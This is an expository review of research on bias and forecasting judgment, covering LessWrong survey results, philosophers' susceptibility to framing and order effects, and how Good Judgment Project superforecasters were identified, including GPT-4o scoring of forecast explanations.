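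An appeal to fairness also did little in the experiment by Lindner and colleagues. Reminding some participants that the law forbids discrimination by age, among other things, raised ratings of both applicants slightly but did not reduce the preference for the younger one. However, participants who got the reminder claimed to have given more weight to expertise and less to age.

People who are better at recognizing biases also aren't always better at avoiding them. In the first trial by Morewedge and colleagues, people who had watched the video were better at recognizing and naming biases straight afterwards than people who had played the game, but the players showed less bias in their own answers. The game had made players commit the errors, see their results and try again, while the video had only explained the biases. The two kinds of training also differed in length and content, so it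 isn't clear how much of the players' advantage came from feedback.

Scored feedback may not be enough to improve forecasts without instruction. In the tournaments that Chang and colleagues studied, untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores and how they ranked against others. Yet in the second year, returning untrained forecasters did no better than untrained newcomers, and both groups had an average Brier score of 0.39. One reason may be that forecasters can see from a score how far off they were, but not what to change.

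## Are members of the rationality community less biased?

Members of the rationality community do better than students on standard reasoning puzzles, and the most involved members do best. It is much less clear that taking part in the community made them less biased. Any advantage they have in calibration is small, and the community's surveys have not directly tested members for myside bias on questions they care about.

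The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its best-known text is the Sequences, a series of his essays on biases and clearer thinking. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in 2012, teaches related techniques at workshops. Members often talk about biases and expect one another to correct for them, so if a public commitment to rationality predicts less bias in any group, it should in this one.

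### Five questions on the 2012 survey

LessWrong users regularly survey themselves. In 2012 a CFAR researcher added five questions adapted from published research on biases, and about 1,100 people answered at least one.

The first was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

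The second offered a choice between $55 today and $75 in 60 days. Taking the $55 suggests extreme impatience. The third described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which has more days when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller one, because percentages vary more in small samples.

The fourth tested the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. Respondents chose a drug for a poor patient who has 100 migraines a year:

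- Drug A reduces the migraines to 30 and costs $350 a year.
- Drug B reduces them to 50 and costs $100.
- Drug C reduces them to 60 and also costs $100.

Drug C is the decoy. Nobody should want it, but it makes Drug B look better by comparison, so the researcher counted Drug A as the less biased choice.

The last question tested anchoring. Respondents generated a random three-digit number, said whether the world's tallest redwood was more or less than that many feet tall, and then guessed its height. Higher guesses from people with higher numbers would indicate that the number influenced them.

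The researcher measured involvement by combining how people used the site, how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, whether they had attended meetups, and their karma (points from other users' votes). The table compares the most and least involved thirds with the earlier published samples.

| Question | Published sample | Least involved third | Most involved third |
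|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and Anne: correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Chose $75 later | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose drug A | no figure | 44% | 57% |
| Rise in redwood guess per extra 100 feet in the random number | 55 feet | 9 feet | 17 feet |

Respondents did better than the published samples on all four questions that allowed a comparison, but they still showed bias on two or three of them. More than half got the puzzle about Anne wrong, and the random number still influenced their guesses about the redwood.

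More involved respondents did clearly better on some questions. Of the most involved third, 52% gave the better answer to all of the first three questions, compared with 26% of the least involved. Across the first four questions, involvement correlated at 0.28 with the share of better answers. If we picked two respondents at random, the more involved one would have the higher share about 59% of the time.

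The people most involved in the rationality community did no better on anchoring than others, and possibly slightly worse. The analysis included only the 578 Americans, because people elsewhere may not think in feet, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### Did the community make them better?

The comparison with published samples shows very little about the community's influence, because its members were unusual to begin with. About a third of the respondents reported an IQ, and the average was 139. Some may have exaggerated, but the SAT scores they reported were about as impressive.

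The CFAR researcher tried to allow for this by estimating how a member with an IQ of 100 would have done. The estimated scores were still better than those of the published samples, but they were extrapolated from members whose IQs were probably well above 100. In the previous year's survey, the lowest reported IQ was 110 (*2011 Survey Results*).

Comparing members with one another is more informative. Controlling for test scores narrowed the gap between the most and least involved thirds only from 27 to 24 percentage points on the puzzle about Anne and from 18 to 16 on the one about hospitals, so test scores explain little of the gaps. However, this check leaves out the respondents who gave no test scores, about a quarter of the total, and they may differ from the rest. Among the most involved third, only 35% of those who gave no scores got all of the first three questions right, compared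 with 50% of the lowest scorers.

Some respondents had probably seen the problems before. The researcher preferred biases that LessWrong had not discussed in detail, but one reader thought that the site had covered the puzzle about Anne. The hospital problem comes from a famous 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which people who read about biases are likely to know. The researcher did not ask respondents whether they recognised the questions, so we can't check whether the gap remains when those who did are excluded.

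Even people who had never seen a problem had good reason to expect a trick on a rationality website's survey. They could therefore guess what kind of problem it was, and had less need to notice the trick on their own.

Another possible explanation is that devoted members might take more care over the survey. One reader used the public data to check whether people who solved the puzzle about Anne left fewer questions blank. They left about 17 blank on average, while those who got it wrong left about 18, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against effort as the main explanation for the gap among members, but it doesn't show whether effort affected the comparison between members and students in a laboratory.

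The decoy question can't properly detect the effect, because everyone saw all three drugs. A proper test would offer some people all three and others only A and B. People may also have chosen A because they calculated that it was worth the money. Compared with B, it costs $250 more and prevents 20 more migraines, which is $12.50 for each three-hour bout of severe pain avoided. The most involved members may just have been more likely to weigh the extra cost against the extra benefit, which is a useful habit but not the same as resisting a decoy.

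Finally, people decide for themselves how involved to be. Respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the better answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had never heard of them. Reading the essays may have produced that difference, or careful reasoners may have been more willing to read hundreds of essays on reasoning. The number of minutes people spent on the site each day had almost no correlation with their answers (0.03).

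### No test of convictions

None of the five questions concerned a subject that respondents were likely to feel strongly about. As with questionnaires on open-mindedness, doing well on such questions may not carry over to subjects on which people have taken sides. One LessWrong reader who had met many members found some impressively rational in everyday life, but thought about as many others would ace the test and still be blind to their own motivated reasoning. This is one person's impression, but the survey provides no evidence against it.

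The surveys offer weak evidence that members' factual beliefs line up with their politics. In 2014, respondents who gave a higher probability to human-caused global warming also tended to want higher taxes, with a correlation of 0.39. The right tax rate has little bearing on whether the planet is warming, so a group that judged each issue purely on its own evidence might show a weaker link. But people can also form such clusters of views by trusting different experts, and the survey had no comparison group to show whether the link is weaker among LessWrong members than among other people.

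### Are long-time members better calibrated?

Having seen a problem before helps less with calibration, because people have to judge how much they know about a new question. Calibration is also one of the easier skills to practise, and the community has always emphasized it.

The early results were encouraging. In 2011, respondents guessed the year Isaac Newton published his *Principia* (1687) and stated how confident they were. Their average confidence was 34%, but 42% were right, so the group was underconfident. *2011 Survey Results* reports that those who gave themselves more than a 50% chance were generally well calibrated, although 29% of those who claimed to be completely certain were wrong.

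Respondents were poorly calibrated in the next two surveys. In 2012, they guessed the year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born (1701). On average, they were again about 34% confident of being within 20 years, but only about 16% were right. The result was much the same among the roughly 210 respondents with at least two years in the community and 100 karma points. In 2013, respondents estimated the population of Europe. Those who were roughly 90% sure of being close were right 49% of the time. The experienced members again looked poorly calibrated, though very few of them were that confident.

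A single question is a poor test of calibration, even with many respondents, because sensible people can all make the same mistake. Bayes is known for a kind of statistics that became popular only recently, so a sensible person might well place him too late. *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, a philosophy paper, argues more generally that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated on a test, so researchers should first work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be and then compare real people with that. A misleading question could therefore make the whole community look overconfident, but it doesn't explain why the veterans did no better than everyone else on the same question.

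The 2013 survey included another test that does not depend on knowing history or geography. Respondents could choose to cooperate or to improve their own chance of winning a prize at the others' expense, and 647 of them gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the share of people who would cooperate. The true share was 71.6%, and only 53% of the ranges contained it, about 37 percentage points short of the 90% target. The ordinary American adults in the study by Haran and colleagues missed their target by only 28 points, although the two tasks were very different.

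### A dispute over ten trivia questions

The 2014 survey improved on this by asking ten questions, on subjects such as the largest bone in the body and the best-selling computer game. The survey's organiser analysed each question separately and concluded that members were badly underconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. In this analysis, long-time members did no better than newcomers.

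Another reader pointed out that grouping questions by how they turned out can make a well-calibrated person look miscalibrated. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and before every flip Martin says he is 80% sure of heads. He is perfectly calibrated. But if someone later separates the heads from the tails, Martin looks underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. Sorting trivia questions by how many people got them right can create the same illusion.

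The researcher who had analysed the 2012 bias questions for CFAR then looked at all ten questions together. For each person, he added up the stated probabilities, which gave the number of answers the person expected to get right, and subtracted the number they actually got right.

| Group | Expected | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,141 people) | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
| Had read the Sequences (357) | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
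| Had attended a CFAR workshop (91) | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |
| Had at least 1,000 karma (127) | 4.98 | 4.83 | 0.14 |
| Had high test scores (260) | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 |

On average, people overestimated their scores by less than half a question. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so he also checked whether confidence rose with accuracy. When people were 10 percentage points more confident, their answers were about 9 points more likely to be right, which is close to ideal.

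People with closer ties to the community were less overconfident, but the correlation was only −0.085. In about 53% of random pairs, the person with closer ties would be the less overconfident one. Test scores predicted overconfidence more strongly (correlations of around −0.16 to −0.19), and the comparison between members did not control for test scores.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Ten answers give a very rough picture of one person's calibration, so a link this weak is easy to miss. The second analysis is better because it avoids the sorting problem, but it still shows only a slight advantage for long-time members. Its author worked for an organisation that sells rationality training, so an independent replication would be useful. However, other people could check his calculations, because most respondents had let the organisers publish their answers.

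### Workshops, later surveys and forecasting contests

The 91 workshop participants in the 2014 survey knew slightly less trivia than the other respondents and overestimated themselves by less. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The participants had also chosen to pay for a workshop on thinking better, so they may have differed from the other respondents before they attended.

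CFAR has followed up with participants a year after a workshop to see how their lives, thinking and behavior had changed. But many participants are in their twenties, when a lot changes in a year anyway. To attribute the changes to the workshop, CFAR would need to compare participants with similar applicants who did not attend, ideally with attendance decided at random. Testing participants' judgment would also be more informative than asking them how they had changed.

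More recent surveys have not settled the matter, partly because fewer people take them. The LessWrong survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 but only 279 in 2024. The 2024 survey asked about goal factoring, a CFAR technique for identifying which goals an activity serves and whether there is a better way to reach them. About 37% of workshop participants said they were comfortable with it, compared with about 11% of other respondents. The organiser warned that this was "basically measuring a vibe" and that there were only a dozen or so participants. People who had been taught a technique would be expected to be more comfortable with it, and being comfortable with it does not show that they make better decisions.

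The 2024 survey also tested whether respondents' preferences were consistent. Four questions, spread through the survey, asked them to trade things such as money, IQ points and access to AI chatbots against one another. The questions formed a loop, so a consistent person's exchange rates should multiply to 1. Consistency was poor, though some of the inconsistency may come from differences in wording, a few extreme answers, or the fact that an additional amount of something is usually worth less than the first. Again, nobody outside the community answered the same questions.

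The same gap makes the survey's forecasting scores hard to interpret. Average Brier scores were between about 0.20 and 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 that people would get by answering 50% every time. How good those scores are depends on how hard the questions were.

In forecasting contests, members of the rationality community and outsiders can answer the same questions. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which many members read, runs a yearly contest with the forecasting website Metaculus. *Open Thread 419*, a post on the blog, reports that Peter Wildeford won one contest with 2,975 participants. Wildeford is a leader at two organisations in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps heavily with the rationality community. He regularly finishes in roughly the top 20, which takes skill, but one outstanding forecaster's results reveal very little about the average member. To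 learn whether membership predicts accuracy, the organisers would have to compare the average scores of members and non-members, preferably among people with similar forecasting experience.

### Professional philosophers

Professional philosophers are a useful comparison because they have years of training in careful argument and their careers depend on it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this background protects philosophers from being swayed by irrelevant details.

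One test in a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, a person can save the five by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards a single victim. In another, the only way is to push someone in front of it. Most people think pushing is worse, but participants were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about pushing first. The order has no bearing on whether either act is wrong, yet it influenced philosophers at least as much as it influenced other people.

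A 2015 follow-up study added a test of framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In the test, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain option when it is described as 200 people being saved, and the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying. Philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, and were no less prone to them than academics in other fields.

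Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce their bias. Participants who were familiar with the problems, already had a stable opinion on them, or even claimed expertise in the issues were no less biased either.

These results are evidence against the idea that knowing about a bias is enough to avoid it, but they come from only a few scenarios, and philosophers may do better on others. The type of problem may also matter. Someone who has read about the two hospitals can remember that the answer is the smaller one. There is no answer to the trolley problem that a person could memorise to avoid order effects, because the bias lies in how the first case influences their judgement of the second. Anchoring is similar. Several LessWrong readers realised that the random number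 was there to influence them, but they could not work out from this how tall a redwood is, or how far the number had already moved their guess.

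## How were superforecasters chosen, and did questionnaires help?

The Good Judgment Project, a research team at the University of Pennsylvania, chose its superforecasters solely by the accuracy of their forecasts. Volunteers also filled in questionnaires about how they think, but their answers were only weakly related to their accuracy.

### A season of forecasts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts from many people, and the Good Judgment Project won. IARPA chose the questions, so no group could pick ones that suited its methods.

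*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers came from professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and similar sources. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and spent about two hours on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and thinking style before forecasting. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season got a fixed payment of $150 or $250. The only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

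One question was whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The project scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores.

Suppose a question stays open for 20 days and the event then happens. Martin gives it a 60% chance for the first ten days and 90% for the last ten. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, he scores 0.32 on each of the first ten days and 0.02 on each of the last ten, for an average of 0.17. If he had never revised his forecast, he would have scored 0.32.

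Mellers and colleagues analysed the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average score was 0.30. Someone who always spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

### Picking the top 2%

Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end, the project ranked forecasters against others who had worked under the same conditions, for example alone or in a team, and invited the top 2% to join elite teams for the next season. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, stress that superforecasters were chosen based only on this ranking.

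A high rank after one season could be luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of 100 coin tosses, the best 20 will get about 62 right on average. If those 20 guess another 100 tosses, they will average about 50. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and because of it, the project had to check how its top performers did afterward.

Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed at the top for two years in a row, with high accuracy across hundreds of questions on many topics. But by then they were working in elite teams, which may have offset any drop in accuracy as their earlier good luck faded.

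A comparison that leaves out the elite teams avoids this problem. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered about 15 on average, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the early leaders stayed ahead by about half the typical spread between people. Training or working in ordinary teams may explain some of their lead, but luck alone would not have kept them ahead for two years.

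### How much did the elite teams help?

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". It reports support for four explanations of their accuracy: ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a stimulating environment.

The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams of about 15, which provides the best evidence about the effect of environment. Team members shared news articles, argued about the evidence, and forecast more accurately than people who worked alone. Superforecasters also had the advantage of working in teams, and their teammates were unusually good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these elite teams beat every other group, and their members were more likely to share news and ask one another questions.

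*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed all four years of the tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Of 29 variables, membership of an elite team had by far the strongest link with accuracy. Schuler and colleagues point out that people got into the elite teams by forecasting well, not by random assignment. The project would have had to choose at random which top performers joined an elite team to separate the effect of the teams from the talent of their members.

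Schuler and colleagues also scored the forecasts with late errors counted more heavily than early ones, because forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. On this measure the elite teams' lead grew, but ordinary teams and training no longer had a clear benefit. If ordinary teamwork adds so little, more of the elite teams' lead probably came from picking good forecasters. However, superforecasters may also have worked together better than ordinary teams did.

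### What the questionnaires added

Mellers and colleagues correlated volunteers' accuracy with their self-reports and performance on the intake tests, the conditions they worked in, and their behaviour during the tournament. In this table, a positive correlation means that people with more of the trait or behaviour forecast more accurately.

| Trait, condition or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy |
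|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | 0.10 |

If we picked two of these forecasters at random, the one with the higher AOT score would be the more accurate one about 53% of the time. The figure is 57% for cognitive ability and 66% for frequent updating.

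The link between AOT and accuracy also depended on the choice of analysis. It was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork, but AOT made a small contribution in a more elaborate model that included people's behaviour. This is what one would expect if the link is real but very weak.

Cognitive ability was a better predictor, but it became weaker over time. Scores on a test of visual patterns correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped lower-scoring forecasters catch up.

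People with high AOT scores, who tend to agree that people should revise their beliefs, hardly updated their forecasts more often than others did. The correlation between AOT scores and how often people updated was only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation with time spent before forecasting was also 0.05, even though Haran and colleagues had found that high scorers looked longer at screens of coloured balls.

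However, frequent updaters did not start out with better judgment. When Mellers and colleagues scored only the first forecast on each question, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared. Frequent updaters did better because they kept up with events, which takes time and interest as well as an open mind.

The project also asked volunteers whether they were more like hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big idea, or foxes, who draw on many small ones. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that, among political experts, foxes were less overconfident than hedgehogs. In the tournament, calling oneself a fox was not reliably linked to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein found the same when they added two more years of data.

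### Almost everyone claimed to be open-minded

The correlation with AOT may be weak partly because the volunteers had such similar scores. They averaged 5.91 on a seven-point scale, and none of the 743 scored below the midpoint. Correlations shrink when scores vary so little, a problem called range restriction. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate it with an imaginary tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140, where IQ would probably seem to matter little.

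There is a standard formula for estimating the correlation in a more varied population:

adjusted r = (r × u) / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among the volunteers, and u is how many times as widely scores vary in the larger population as among the volunteers. If AOT scores varied twice as much in the larger population, the correlation of 0.10 would rise to about 0.20. The person with the higher AOT score would be the better forecaster in 56% of random pairs instead of 53%. This assumes that an extra point of AOT makes the same difference at the bottom of the scale as at the top, which nobody could check in this sample.

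Range restriction probably doesn't explain why ability was the better predictor, because the volunteers were unusual in ability too. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on problems like the bat-and-ball one, close to the 2.18 that MIT students averaged in earlier research. Differences in ability still predicted accuracy about twice as strongly as differences in AOT.

The adjusted figure also may not be the right one for an employer. Applicants for a job that requires good judgment are likely to praise open-mindedness as much as the tournament's volunteers did. If so, the lower correlation better indicates how much an employer can learn from their answers.

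### A second tournament

IARPA later sponsored another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used it in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* to study who forecasts well and how soon they can be identified. The first season had 326 active volunteers, and the second, in 2019, had 547 people recruited and paid through Mechanical Turk. The table shows correlations with accuracy as ranges because the researchers measured accuracy in three ways.

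| Measure | Season 1, volunteers | Season 2, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Numeracy | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| AOT | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Political knowledge | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Education | 0.13 to 0.17 | −0.08 to −0.03 |

Ability test scores predicted forecasting accuracy in both seasons. Scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted it about as well among the volunteers, but hardly at all among the paid workers.

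The paid workers were less select than the volunteers, and only 11% had a bachelor's degree. If range restriction had been hiding a strong link between AOT and accuracy, the link should have shown up in this group. But the questionnaire's reliability, which reflects how well a person's answers to the different statements agree, was only 0.24 here, compared with 0.64 in the first season. With so much noise, even a strong link would have been hard to see.

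The second season's results are also not entirely consistent. When Himmelstein and colleagues analysed all the predictors together, AOT accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy that the predictors explained, which is hard to reconcile with correlations close to zero. The questionnaire was so unreliable that neither result is strong evidence.

### After twenty questions

Before a tournament starts, organisers have no results, so even a weak questionnaire might help them. Himmelstein and colleagues tested how long that advantage lasts. As questions closed, they repeatedly predicted people's accuracy on later questions from two kinds of information: intake tests and questionnaires, and past performance (people's accuracy so far and the number of forecasts they had made).

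In both seasons, past performance was the better predictor after just 20 questions had closed. By then the volunteers had made an average of 36 forecasts each, and the paid workers only 9. In the first season, the number of forecasts was more informative than their accuracy until about 40 questions had closed.

The researchers then tried to predict accuracy on a new set of questions from the first season. Predictions from the intake measures alone correlated with actual accuracy at 0.22, and predictions from past performance at up to 0.41. Using both gave 0.39, so the tests and questionnaires added nothing to a good record of past forecasts. The researchers reported this result for all the intake measures together, including the ability tests, but not for AOT alone.

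The intake measures were more useful for combining the forecasts of a crowd. A simple average of everyone's forecasts in the first season had a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people who looked promising on the intake measures improved it to 0.239, close to the 0.238 researchers got by using the best measure of past accuracy. An organiser who needs good forecasts on the first day therefore has reason to test people. But the gain came from a whole set of measures, so it provides little evidence about the value of asking people how open-minded they are.

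### Which predictors were strongest?

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed 16 papers on what distinguishes good forecasters. The papers used different questions, people and ways of scoring, so their results are hard to compare. To compare the predictors fairly, they also analyzed data from 515 forecasters who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project.

The researchers randomly split the questions each person had answered into two halves, measured how people behaved on one half, and checked whether this predicted their accuracy on the other. Intake tests and questionnaires didn't need this split. As before, positive numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

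| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Staying close to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.27 |
| AOT | 0.10 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Calling oneself a fox | 0.08 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the subject | 0.00 |
| Having an advanced degree | −0.01 |
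| Calling oneself conscientious | −0.13 |

The people who agreed with the crowd did well because a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Agreement with the crowd is a useful measure because an organiser can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome, but it could penalise a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong.

The four self-descriptions in the table (AOT, being a fox, expertise and conscientiousness) predicted accuracy less well than the ability tests did, and people who called themselves conscientious were slightly less accurate than others. The AOT figure matches the one from Mellers and colleagues, but both come from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

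Atanasov and Himmelstein also used a statistical method that drops any predictor that doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. It dropped AOT from every model, including those that used no information about past accuracy. It kept cognitive ability only in the models without past accuracy, where it made a small contribution.

### Are open-minded people superforecasters?

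Popular accounts of this research often stress open-mindedness. Quartz's *Some people really are better at predicting the future*, for example, presents active open-mindedness as one of the traits that set the best forecasters apart. The best forecasters are more open-minded on average, but this does not mean that an open-minded person is likely to be a superforecaster.

Superforecasters can be more open-minded than other forecasters as a group even if a high AOT score barely raises a person's chance of being one. Suppose accuracy and AOT scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.10, and the top 2% of forecasters become superforecasters. On average, superforecasters would score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on AOT than forecasters overall, or roughly 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. But among forecasters who score one standard deviation above the average on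 AOT, only about 2.5% would be superforecasters, compared with 2% of all forecasters. Even at a correlation of 0.20, the figure would be about 3%.

Superforecasters may well be more open-minded than the general public, but so were the other volunteers, by their own account. Someone who talked to superforecasters would notice how keen they were on evidence and changing their minds, but she would probably hear much the same from the people at the bottom of the leaderboard.

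The project did not use foxiness to choose superforecasters or to weight anyone's forecasts, but some accounts get the selection wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite David Epstein's book *Range*, which says that the project identified "a small group of the foxiest forecasters". Epstein told them he planned to correct the sentence in future editions.

Atanasov also asked 30 Twitter users which of four measures had the strongest link with accuracy. Active open-mindedness was the most popular answer, at 40%. Fewer than 20% chose the correct answer, the size of people's forecast updates. Such a small, informal poll proves little, but it suggests that the idea that superforecasters are open-minded has spread.

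That could make the questionnaires even less useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that once a self-report measure becomes well known, people learn which answers will make them look good. If Ruth has read about superforecasters, she knows to tell her interviewers that she is a fox who updates her beliefs often.

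## What predicts good judgment better than self-description?

A record of past forecasts is the best predictor of how accurately someone will forecast. For people without a record, reasoning tests and the explanations they write for their forecasts are the most promising substitutes. Both have usually correlated much more strongly with accuracy than questionnaires on open-mindedness have, though researchers have rarely compared either with self-description in the same group of people.

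### Scoring explanations by computer

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used the AI model GPT-4o to score more than 55,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The median explanation was 35 words long. One forecaster, for example, gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, explaining that time was running out and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

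The researchers drew up a list of 60 reasoning patterns, such as using past cases to estimate a probability, considering how much time is left, oversimplifying, and relying on gut feeling. They recorded in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. GPT-4o then gave every explanation a 0, 1 or 2 for each pattern, at a total cost of about $400. After dropping ten patterns that hardly ever appeared, the researchers combined the rest:

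text score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Each x is the explanation's score on one pattern, each w is that pattern's weight, and b is a constant. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find the weights that best predicted accuracy, with a weight of zero for patterns that added little. They always tested the weights on questions or forecasters not used to calculate them.

Among people who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the text score correlated with accuracy at 0.51. Older methods, which mostly count different kinds of words, correlated at 0.39. For single forecasts, the text score's correlation was only 0.19, partly because luck has such a large effect on any one forecast.

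Causal reasoning had a small negative weight in predicting good judgment, and statistical reasoning had a small positive one, even though GPT-4o found causal reasoning in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%.

### Explanations compared with a track record

Karvetski and colleagues also compared the text score with other predictors of accuracy, using three pairs of consecutive seasons. The table shows the average correlations, where positive numbers again mean more accurate forecasts.

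| Measure | Accuracy over a season | Accuracy of a single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Text score | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Older text analysis | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Word count | 0.30 | 0.03 |

If we picked two forecasters at random, the one with the better record would be more accurate the next season about 75% of the time. The figure is 69% for the text score and 60% for word count.

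The comparison is somewhat biased against past accuracy, the only measure from the previous season. The others came from the same season as the accuracy they were used to predict, so an organiser could not have known them when the season began.

Some of these correlations probably also reflect participation. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, and the text score for a season took the number of questions into account. Participation can't explain most of the text score's success, because the earlier correlation of 0.51 was calculated without either adjustment.

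### Displaying open-mindedness

One of the 60 patterns, "Actively Open Minded", was a willingness to look for contrary evidence and change one's mind because of it. It is a rare chance to test whether open-mindedness predicts accuracy better when people show it in their work than when they profess it on a questionnaire.

It added almost nothing to the text score. The table shows its weights alongside those of some other patterns. The two columns use different measures of accuracy, so weights can be compared only within a column.

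| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fits the explanation | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Considering the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Actively open-minded | 0 | 0.003 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Oversimplifying | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |

A weight shows what a pattern adds once the other patterns are in the formula, not how closely it is related to accuracy by itself. Open-mindedness may have got a low weight because other patterns overlapped with it. For example, GPT-4o marked an explanation for confirmation bias if it gave evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence of any other, which is close to the opposite of open-mindedness. With a simpler method that kept every pattern, the weight of open-mindedness for forecasters rose to 0.019, still well below the 0.054 for a forecast that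 fits its explanation.

A 35-word explanation also leaves little room to discuss contrary evidence. Even so, one-sided reasoning was more useful as a sign of poor judgment than visible open-mindedness was as a sign of good judgment. Acknowledging conflicting considerations, with words such as "however" or "on the other hand", got no weight.

### Weak forecasters are easier to spot

The text score was more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for finding the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by text score. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third lowest, by 0.12 across the middle three groups, and by 0.08 across the top three.

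For single forecasts, nearly all of the improvement was in the bottom third. A very low score for the explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast, but a high score is little reason to prefer that forecast to one with an average score. Perhaps poor reasoning is easy to see in a written explanation, while some of what makes a forecaster excellent never gets written down.

### Human readers reward length

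Forecasters tended to rate longer explanations as more useful, though length had almost no correlation with forecast accuracy (−0.03). In the tournament's last season, they rated other people's explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist of good forecasting habits. Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated at 0.62 with length, measured as the square root of the word count.

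The ratings correlated at only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the text score. Raters generally liked the right things, such as facts and concrete detail, and disliked vagueness and gut feeling. But they gave length far too much weight and barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast. They also often disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

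However, the raters saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. This probably explains some of GPT-4o's advantage, because a forecast that fitted its explanation was the most useful positive sign in the text score, and the raters could not check for it.

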